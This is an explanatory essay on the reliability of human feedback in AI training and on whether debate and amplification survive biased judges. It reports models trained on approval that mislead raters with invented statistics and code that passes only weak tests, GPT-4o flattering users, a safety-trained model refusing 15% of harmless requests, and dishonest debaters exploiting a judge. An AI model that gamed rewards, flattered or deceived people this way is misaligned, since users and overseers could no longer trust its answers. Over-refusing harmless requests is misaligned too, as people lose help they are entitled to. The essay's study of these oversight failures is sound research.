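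The researchers hired 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, for the reading task. For the programming task, they hired 10 university students with Python experience. The raters judged answers from the same model before and after preference training, without knowing which version had produced each answer. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own test cases. To reward accuracy, the researchers paid $3 for a correct judgment on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one.

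Wen and colleagues used three rewards in training. For the reading task, one reward model learned from the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, there weren't enough human judgments to train on, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle. This imitated raters in a pilot, who had written two or three simple tests and trusted the result.

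| Task and reward | Raters' accuracy, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 57.1% to 41.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 59.2% to 51.8% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 68.7% to 54.3% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were hardly more often correct. In the first row, accuracy fell below the 50% that guessing would give. The raters kept up their effort, using the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

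The trained reading model became better at defending wrong answers. It invented statistics or chose misleading quotations, and its arguments were less likely to contain contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one case its program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the first test a rater tried.

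The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so a rater reading 240 words a minute could finish only about a fifth of one in the three minutes allowed. This probably explains why accuracy was so low before training, but not why it fell afterward, since the time limit was the same. The largest fall also came from the reward model trained on untimed judgments, so hurried labels aren't necessary for the effect. Wen and colleagues had no group of raters who judged the trained models' answers with unlimited time, so we don't know whether such raters would have caught the invented statistics or found them just as convincing.

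The training itself is also in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the setup unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. They reran only one of the experiments, with the problems corrected, and found no evidence for the original claims. They do accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

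Despite the criticism, raters with relevant experience and a bonus for accuracy did approve many more wrong answers from models that had trained on an imperfect reward. But the criticism makes it unclear whether an ordinary, properly working training run would produce such answers. Wen and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by training models on the correct answers instead, which improved the models' accuracy and misled raters much less often. However, a model can improve in a buggy setup when its reward is right and still exploit the bugs when its reward is wrong. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters, and the results are too uncertain to estimate what happens at a frontier developer.

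### Raters who contradict themselves

The experiments on confident and misleading answers used questions with correct answers, but a rater judging whether advice is appropriate may not have a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of survey research on this problem. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people, asked the same political question twice, gave almost unrelated answers. People often answer because they want to be cooperative or don't want to seem ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can change the results considerably.

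Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for whether a label reflects a real preference:

- Does the rater give a similar score to the same item later?
- Does the score survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Does it survive a change in the order of the answers?
- Does the rater take a consistent position on different items about the same value?

These checks can't detect raters who consistently understand a word differently from each other. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check and still disagree.

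Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello". The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, and in 14 had made one up on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. They acknowledge that these classifications are interpretations. The 44 cases also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

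PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that said nearly the same thing in different words. In about one comparison in six, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. Two of these pairs show the difference between random and shared error. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49 because the changes canceled out. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% changed their score that much, and the averages were 80 and 65. A model trained on the reactor scores would learn that one wording of a dangerous request is considerably less harmful than the other, however many raters the developer hired.

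### What happens when the inconsistent raters leave

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The raters they kept gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than those they removed. If inconsistent raters erred at random, the two groups should have had similar averages.

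This result uses a different measure of inconsistency from the one based on repeated greetings. Language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the spread of the rater's scores within the theme by the spread expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on that theme more alike than prompts in general, while a ratio around 1 means the theme makes no difference to the spread.

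A careful rater can also have a high ratio. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt about cruelty to animals, while another gives 15 to a question about how to report cruelty and 95 to a request for a graphic story about it. The second rater has a larger spread within the theme and may well be the better judge, but a developer using this measure could remove that person.

The 18.6% should also be read with caution. In simulations with panels of five raters, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panel came only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when it came only from the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Both halves changed some verdicts, so many of those prompts were probably close calls on which almost any smaller group of raters might reach a different result.

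The finding shows that removing raters is a decision about policy as well as quality, because a developer that filtered this dataset would get a stricter standard of harm. The researchers say it is still an open question whether the developer would also get a better reward model.

These results seem to reflect people in general more than working conditions. Inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and age, education, politics and other traits predicted very little of it, so a vendor couldn't avoid it by hiring different people. Ghafouri and colleagues list time pressure as a reason people rely on superficial features, and they recommend pay that doesn't penalize careful thought, but they tested neither. It is plausible that raters who are unsure what they think rely more on wording when they have only three minutes to decide, and one could test this by giving people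 the same pairs of prompts with different amounts of time.

### Could a rater's distress reach the model?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters who have worked under stress for a long time start to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, and put off practical advice. If many raters on a project were under the same strain, they would make the same error, and the trained model might comfort a distressed user when it should direct that person to help.

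This is a hypothesis, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no evidence that stress has changed any rater's labels or any model's behavior. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label violent or abusive material, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who compare answers. But some raters do both kinds of work, and comparison tasks can include prompts about suicide or abuse, so the hypothesis isn't far-fetched.

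The proposed audit uses 200 prompts. A quarter are about trauma and grief, a quarter are about loneliness, a quarter are neutral questions, and the rest fall between needing emotional support and warranting a refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures, among other things, how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and the ratio of validation to advice. These measures should rise on all kinds of prompt if a model is simply warm, but mainly on prompts about distress if the hypothesis is right.

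The planned pilot would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from successive stages of training. It can show whether the measurements work, but not whether raters' stress affects the model, because GPT-4o rather than people rated Tulu 3's newly generated comparisons and the pilot has no information about human raters' working conditions. Even if a commercial model showed the predicted pattern, the pattern could have another cause, such as the developer wanting the model to sound caring.

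The most direct prediction is that raters prefer unconditional validation more strongly the more distressing material they have seen. Testing this would require records of each rater's work over time, which developers and vendors don't publish. Researchers could also compare ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions, though Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that deliberately distressing people would need ethical review.

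### Can a developer repair the labels?

These four projects show that people believe confident answers, approve persuasive mistakes and contradict themselves, sometimes under time limits or piece rates. None of the projects compared raters who had different time limits or pay, so they don't show how much better the labels would be without those conditions. A large developer could afford to test this by randomly giving raters either three minutes or thirty for the same comparisons, training a reward model on each set of labels, and having experts check the answers that the two resulting models write.

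Until then, a developer has to repair labels without knowing exactly what is wrong with them. Filtering has an uncertain record. OpenAI's summary project found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve its reward model, and the PluriHarms result shows how a filter can change the standard the model learns. Buying more labels helps when raters guess at random, but not when they share a preference for fluency.

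Developers can also change the training so that it tolerates wrong labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites as examples *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which deals with noisy feedback, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2026), which allows the chance of an error to depend on the comparison. The simplest correction assumes that wrong labels are random and that the developer knows how many there are. If half the labels are coin flips and 55% of all labels favor the accurate answer, the developer can calculate that the figure would be 60% without the coin flips.

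The same correction makes a shared error worse. Suppose haste moves all raters 15 points toward the fluent answer, so the share choosing the other answer falls from its true 60% to 45%. A developer who assumed that half of these labels were coin flips would work backwards to 40%, which is even further from the truth. The developer couldn't detect the mistake from the labels alone, because a 45% share could come from raters who split 40 to 60 when they judged carefully and flipped coins half the time, or from hurried raters who would have split 60 to 40 with more time. Telling these cases apart would take evidence from outside the dataset, for example from asking people with enough time to judge a sample of the same pairs again.

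## How much of the judgment now comes from rubrics, AI judges and users?

A developer that distrusts hurried labels can replace some of them with other sources of judgment. A language model can compare or score answers, a program can check mathematics and code, and users can click a thumb up or down. A person still decides something in each case, but that person may be writing a principle, a criterion or a test, and may never see the answer being judged. Leading developers don't seem to publish how much of their training relies on each source, but research papers explain how each one works, which shows where people make the decisions.

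### Principles applied by a model

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The researchers started with a model that raters had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to criticize its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. They repeated this several times and trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.

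The second stage is RLHF with a model in the rater's place. The trained model writes two answers to a prompt, A and B. Another model, the AI judge, reads both along with a principle, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to A and B become the label. If the AI judge gives A a probability of 80%, the label for A is 0.8, whereas a rater's slight preference for A counts as a full vote for A. When the AI judge wrote out its reasoning first, it assigned almost all the probability to one answer every time. The researchers got better results by restricting those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

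The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and from 135,296 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful answer. AI therefore supplied 57% of the labels. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the new one less harmful than models trained on human labels about harm.

The researchers supplied human judgment about harm mainly through the 16 principles, which they admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. They thought a larger group should eventually redo the principles. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the other 140,335.

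Anthropic had reason to want fewer human labels about harm, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers and its earlier assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects as a result. With written principles, the company could change what it rewarded without collecting new labels. But models trained for too long on the AI judge's preferences became harsh, or answered most hostile prompts by telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers noticed this by reading the answers, and rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction.

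### Rules as yes-or-no questions

A principle about harm leaves the AI judge to work out what harm is. OpenAI wanted its own policy to decide more of that. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split the policy into short statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A grader, which is another language model, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

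R = R_h + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ...

R_h is the score from a reward model trained on human rankings of helpfulness. Each φ is the grader's probability for one statement, and each w is that statement's weight.

In an invented example, the model should refuse a request, and the weights are 1 for an apology, 2 for a refusal and -3 for criticizing the user. If the grader gives probabilities of 0.9, 1 and 0.1 that a polite refusal does these things, the rules add 0.9 + 2 - 0.3 = 2.6 points. If a refusal criticizes the user and the third probability rises to 0.8, the rules add only 0.5. In the experiment, a program used model-written examples to choose weights that would score ideal answers above flawed ones, and flawed ones above forbidden content.

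The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to adjust the grader's instructions. For comparison, they also sent about 6,700 prompts to raters who had labeled similar material for months. For each prompt, a rater produced four answers with a model's help and scored them from 1 to 7. Members of the research team then judged the trained models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

| What the model trained on | Answers free of forbidden content | Harmless requests it didn't refuse |
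|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness labels and raters' safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness labels and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on the raters' labels was the safest, but it refused 15% of harmless requests. The first model trained on these labels had refused every harmless request in the test, because the data contained too few low-scored refusals to teach it when refusing was wrong. Mu and colleagues had to fix the data before making the comparison.

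They also found that some raters judging answers about self-harm favored those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which wouldn't help someone in another country. A rule can correct such an error for every future answer, but only after somebody notices it.

This comparison measures how well each method carries out OpenAI's policy, because the people who judged the answers knew that policy thoroughly. In Coyne's terms, it tests extension. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already deliberated and agreed on the policy, and do not specify how that should happen.

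### From criteria to a reward

A few rules can cover most refusals, but the criteria for a good medical answer depend on the question. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and an AI judge checks a model's answers against them. Researchers at the vendor Scale AI used rubrics like these as a training reward in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

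Their basic formula is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ... + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the AI judge finds that the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer, which counts as correct in the dataset, is to give only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. GPT-4o wrote the seven criteria from that answer.

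In an invented example, Answer A gives the formula and the patient's data, says that such severe acidosis requires care, and then recommends all 780 units. Answer B, in two sentences, recommends about 150 units and explains the danger of giving more. The researchers used the weights below for essential, important and optional criteria and for common errors to avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
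|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation before adjusting the dose | 0.7 | Unclear | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the acid level | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |

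The weights add up to 5.3. Answer B earns 2.6 points, for a reward of 0.49. Answer A shows the calculation but never adjusts the dose, so a strict judge would give it 2.0 points, for a reward of 0.38. A lenient judge who gave credit for the calculation would give it 2.7 points, for a reward of 0.51. That doubtful credit would teach the model to prefer answer A, even though its dose is dangerous.

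A larger weight on the dose would prevent this, but in the researchers' tests, weights made little difference on average. A model trained on rubrics without the category labels that determine the weights scored 38.8% on HealthBench questions, compared with 37.2% for one trained on the full rubrics. In the method that did best overall, the AI judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up points. The judge, rather than whoever wrote the rubric, therefore decides how much the dose counts.

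Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics by different authors. They trained models on the same 3,500 HealthBench questions with different rubrics, then tested the models on 1,000 other questions.

| Reward during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| AI judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
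| Rubrics written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that had seen a good answer wrote criteria about as useful as the clinicians' own, so a developer might pay a doctor for one good answer instead of a complete list of criteria. In some datasets, even the reference answer may come from a stronger model, which makes it hard to tell which person judged what.

One weakness of these scores is that, in the main experiments, the same small model, GPT-4o mini, awarded the rewards in training and graded the finished models on HealthBench. If GPT-4o mini tends to give credit for a calculation that ends in the wrong dose, a model that exploits this in training will also score higher on the test. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, which have fixed answers, training with rubrics beat training with a plain AI score by up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

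### Checks without a judge

In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. In programming, it can run the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, which Gunjal and colleagues treat as a rubric with one criterion. The human decisions come earlier, once for each problem, when someone writes the problem and its answer or chooses the tests. The program can then check any number of attempts, and its results are not affected by fatigue or a confident tone.

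A program that checks answers will miss whatever its author forgot to test. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a model whose code only had to pass two easy tests learned to pass those tests. A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning, which a check of the answer would miss. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes work that adds criteria to penalize false steps in mathematical reasoning. It also describes a project that used automatic checks for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone. Some developers may therefore want a judge as well as a program, even in mathematics.

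### What users rewarded in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and three days later began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In the first of the two reports, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had been trying to improve the model's default personality. A passage reproduced on its community forum under the same title (2025) says that OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that for this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

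OpenAI's second report was more specific about the ratings. According to passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

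An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. The main reward puts a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2 points, even though neither the main reward nor the users' ratings have changed. OpenAI's explanation describes the same kind of shift.

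OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, lists the checks OpenAI made before a release: standard tests of ability, safety tests, experts who try out the model, and A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI had told its testers to concentrate on tone and style, without specific instructions about flattery. Some of them said the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because the A/B tests were positive.

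Users' approval was therefore used twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence that training had worked. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 against having the same vendor's raters train a model and judge it, and their objection applies here too. The expert testers were an independent check, but their only evidence against the favorable numbers from real users was an impression.

In theory, users fit the alignment proposals fairly well, since the overseer in recursive reward modeling is the user. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records only how the answer seemed soon after the user read it. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may be grateful for encouragement to quit, then regret quitting a month later. OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction might be a better guide, but it is harder to measure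 and takes longer to collect.

### Chatbots behind the ratings

AI judgment can also get into the data when people who are paid for their own judgment use a model. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate along with a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using a model for open-ended questions. The first figure comes from an early period of ChatGPT and the second is self-reported, so both are weak evidence of how often today's raters use models.

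Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers who hire crowdworkers. They received 155 usable responses between August 2025 and March 2026, mostly from people who study language technology. Of these respondents, 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those 100 had seen signs of chatbot use. The rate was 60% among researchers with more than five years of experience, who had more projects where they could see it and may also have been better at recognizing it.

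Their evidence was usually indirect. Twenty-eight of the 44 mentioned a style that resembled a chatbot's, and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work. Nine had heard it from the workers themselves. A little over half excluded the suspect answers from their data, while six kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in part of this survey.

The 44% is a share of researchers, so it doesn't measure how many workers used a chatbot or how many answers were affected. The survey also concerns written text. Raters who ask a chatbot which of two answers is better are even harder to catch, because they submit only a choice.

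Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to score raters whose labels may come from a chatbot. The developer first has a chatbot judge the same comparisons as the raters. Take 100 comparisons on which the chatbot chose A, and suppose that careful raters all choose A on the same 60 and B on the other 40. Two careful raters' labels agree 100% of the time when matched on the same comparisons, but only about 52% of the time when matched at random across different comparisons. A careful rater's score is the difference, 48 points.

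A rater who copied the chatbot chose A on all 100 comparisons. This rater agrees with a careful colleague 60% of the time on the same comparison and 60% of the time on different ones, so the score is zero. The method rewards raters for what they know beyond what the chatbot could have told the developer, without requiring anyone to know the right answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this method on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheaters, and it was more robust than the alternatives they tried. It can catch people who copy the chatbot or guess on some of their tasks. Someone who forms an opinion and then adjusts it after reading the chatbot's would be much harder to identify. The method also needs more than one rater for each comparison, and developers often pay for only one.

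### Raters who see a suggestion first

This can happen without a rater breaking any rules, because sometimes the employer supplies the AI's opinion, as when GlobalLogic's managers directed raters to Gemini. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how seeing a model's judgment first affects people's own judgments.

The study's 410 participants came from Prolific. In the main experiment, they tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID and vaccination with any themes that applied, such as the influence of family or mistrust. Five people tagged each excerpt. One group worked alone, and the others saw tags from GPT-4 as plain suggestions, as suggestions labeled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

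| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's tags that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance, from 0 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

GPT-4's performance here is measured by an F1 score, which falls when the model misses a tag that people chose or adds one they didn't. The 0.79 comes from the group with plain suggestions. GPT-4 gave the same tags in both cases, but its score rose because the people marking it had seen its answers. A theme about basing decisions on data went from 4 excerpts to 19.

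Laziness doesn't explain this well. People who saw suggestions took longer than those who didn't, although they spent part of the extra time answering an added question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others and reported more confidence in their work. They adopted most of the suggested tags even when told that the tags came from AI.

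The experiment shows that the tags were no longer an independent opinion once participants saw GPT-4's suggestions. It doesn't show that the suggestions made the tags worse, since GPT-4 may sometimes have understood an excerpt better than the crowd. A developer who looked only at inter-rater agreement would have seen a large improvement. Schroeder and colleagues point out that experts might be harder to sway, and nobody in this study compared two answers to a prompt. Still, a rater with five minutes and a chatbot's verdict on the screen has more reason to accept that verdict than these participants had to accept the suggestions.

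### Who decides, and how often?

The table lists the person behind each kind of judgment. It omits the developer's staff, who choose which judgments to use and how much each should count, as OpenAI's staff did with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

| Source of judgment | Person who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Rater | Once per comparison |
| AI comparisons under written principles | Author of the principles | Once, for every prompt |
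| Rule-based rewards | Author of the policy, and researchers who check the grader | Once per policy, and on 518 answers in OpenAI's experiment |
| Rubrics | Author of the rubric or of the reference answer | Once per prompt |
| Automatic checks | Author of the answer or tests | Once per problem |
| User ratings | User | Whenever the user clicks |

Methods that seem to replace raters still use them. Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards both dealt with safety and still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness, and Anthropic was still buying preference labels in 2026. Spending on human data is large. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day. But that sum covers rubrics, example answers and everything else Mercor sells, so it doesn't show how many comparisons developers still buy.

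Written criteria are attractive for the alignment proposals because a few careful people could decide once for many cases. Each of Anthropic's 16 principles governed more than 11,000 comparisons on average. As with guidelines, the people who write the criteria can spend far longer on each decision than a rater can.

Rubrics save less human work than principles do, because each rubric can grade many answers but only to a single prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried one general list of criteria for every question, and it did worse than rubrics written for each question. Their medical dataset has about 20,000 questions. If a professional needed four hours to write each rubric, covering them all would take 80,000 hours, or a year's work for 40 people. A developer could hire, train and get to know a team of that size, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Many developers instead buy rubrics through vendors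 that add and remove hundreds of people at short notice.

Those writers describe pressures similar to those on raters. Dzieza spoke with more than 30 workers, and in the translation published by 凤凰网, nearly all of them say that the demands grow while the time and pay shrink as a project goes on. Katya's third project for Mercor resembled her first, but she also had to find questions the model would fail, in the same time and for $8 less an hour.

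A retail expert's time limit for a similar task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it. Then she had another chatbot check whether the text sounded like AI and make it sound more human. Vendors strictly forbid this because they are selling verified human expertise.

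Chris, a former television writer, stayed within Mercor's time limits by switching off the timer while he read the instructions and by finishing long tasks without pay. His rubrics may have been as careful as ever, but in Mercor's records the work would appear to fit the time allowed, which makes another cut to that time look reasonable.

An AI judge then adds its own errors. The largest grader in Mu and colleagues' experiment matched the researchers on 94% of statements, and the smallest on 44%. An AI judge that was right 94% of the time on each of seven criteria, with independent errors, would mark all seven correctly for only about 65% of answers. Newer models are probably more accurate, and many single errors wouldn't change which answer wins. As with raters, errors matter most when they always favor the same kind of bad answer.

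Nobody seems to have published how often professionals' rubrics contain mistakes, or whether mistakes are more common under shorter time limits. Mistakes in a rubric are easier to check than mistakes in preference labels, because another doctor can read the criterion about 150 units and object to it, while a click on answer A records no reason. A missing criterion is harder to spot. To notice that a rubric never mentions the patient's kidneys, a reviewer has to think through the case from the beginning, which takes about as much time and knowledge as writing the rubric.

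## Does the difference undermine the alignment proposals?

A critic could turn the evidence about raters into a short argument against the alignment proposals:

1. The case for expecting a proposal to produce a safe AI system depends on human judgments of a certain quality.
2. Developers get their judgments under conditions that don't secure this quality.
3. So the case for the proposal doesn't cover the systems that developers actually train.

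Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge will carry 40 tons if it is built with a certain grade of steel, and the builder then uses untested steel. The bridge may still carry 40 tons, and the calculation may be correct, but nobody can use it to show that this bridge is safe. The critic's conclusion is similarly limited to what people have good reason to believe about an AI system, which could still turn out to be safe.

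### How good do the judgments have to be?

All the proposals depend on human judgment, but some may work even when that judgment is well short of ideal. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the judge was a classifier that named the right digit 48.2% of the time when it saw four random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar chose the four pixels, the honest debater won 85.2% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won 59.7% of the time with four pixels and 74.4% with six, so adding the rule helped more than showing the judge two more pixels.

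*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on human judges. People judged answers to questions about a text after reading either a debate between AI models or a "consultancy", in which a single model argued for an answer that might be wrong. They chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

A good format can therefore make up for some bad judgment, but the errors that remain may be of a worse kind. When the digit classifier was given random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits. In the debates, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably a quirk of the rules. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest one couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have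 had a stroke. Even so, the dishonest debaters had found lies that worked on this particular judge.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same thing for AI systems that do alignment research. Training such a system to satisfy human reviewers would remove the mistakes they notice and leave the ones they are least likely to catch. A reviewer who finds 99% of the errors in a colleague's work might find a far smaller share in the work of a system trained to win that reviewer's approval. The proposals can tolerate a fair number of errors, but not large errors in the same direction on the questions an AI system learns to exploit.

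### Do raters fall short?

The claim that raters' conditions don't ensure good judgment is easy to defend, because it doesn't require showing that the conditions cause bad judgment. A rater with a five-minute cap may still answer carefully, but the cap gives the developer no reason to expect that. There is no direct evidence for the stronger claim that these conditions ruin raters' judgments.

Better conditions might also fix less than the critic expects. In the 2024 debate experiment, judges gave 161 wrong verdicts out of 953, and the researchers reviewed all 161. In 36 of them, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence, and in 7 the judge had picked the wrong answer by accident. More time might have prevented many of these. But most of the wrong verdicts in debates came from poor performance by the debater with the right answer, who usually chose weak quotations, and more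 time would not have let the judge consider passages that neither debater had quoted.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, accepts that current models depend critically on human supervision in training. It lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the reasons supervisors make systematic errors. Paying raters for more time might help with attention, but higher pay won't remove their moral blind spots.

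The critic's conclusion is true of today's models, though partly for a simpler reason. Developers have described training with RLHF, written principles and rubrics, but no developer seems to have claimed that it trained a released model through human-judged debates or amplification. The case for debate therefore wouldn't cover these models even if their raters had a week for each comparison.

### Is the reasoning circular?

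Alignment researchers want an AI system that reliably does what people intend, even when nobody can fully check its work. Their proposals call for an overseer who reliably does what the developer intends, and the developer can't fully check the overseer's work either. A critic can therefore call the proposals circular, because by requiring a reliable, well-motivated judging process they assume part of what they should deliver.

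The charge of circularity is weak when it concerns the overseer's understanding. Every method has to start from some human ability, and extending a modest ability is not circular. Jurors who couldn't analyze a DNA sample decide cases that depend on one, with help from experts on both sides. In debate, the judge likewise settles a small point, and if the method works, this produces an answer to a much larger question.

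*Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that dividing a task keeps people from fully using knowledge they can't put into words, because they need to see the whole task to use it. An experienced nurse may sense from the whole picture that a patient is getting worse, but miss it if she sees one blood pressure reading at a time. Christiano knew about this problem but still proposed dividing tasks, accepting that some abilities would be lost. An overseer in amplification may therefore judge worse than the same person would at leisure, even without a vendor or a time cap.

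The objection is stronger when it concerns motive, because none of the proposals makes an indifferent judge conscientious. The best reply is probably that the proposals make progress by replacing an unfamiliar problem with a familiar one. Employers have centuries of experience in getting honest work out of people, and almost none in getting it out of machines more capable than themselves. But vendors haven't found a reliable way to get honest work from people whose judgments have no known answer to be checked against.

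One suggestion about how to allow for human error is more literally circular. In the version of debate where Bob may replace a small share of the human's answers, someone has to decide how large that share should be. A reply in the discussion of *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes raising it until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it a bit, though it concedes that this option "isn't amazing". The resulting figure would show how much human error the method can allow and still be useful, but not whether people make so few errors.

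### Why bias comes before the protocol

Irving has explained why a better debate format may not be enough by splitting the case for safety into two questions. The first is whether the full process that a debate stands in for, in which people judge every branch, would be safe if someone could run it, even with small disturbances. The second is whether training by debate leads to the same results. If people are systematically biased, the answer to the first question may be no, whatever the format.

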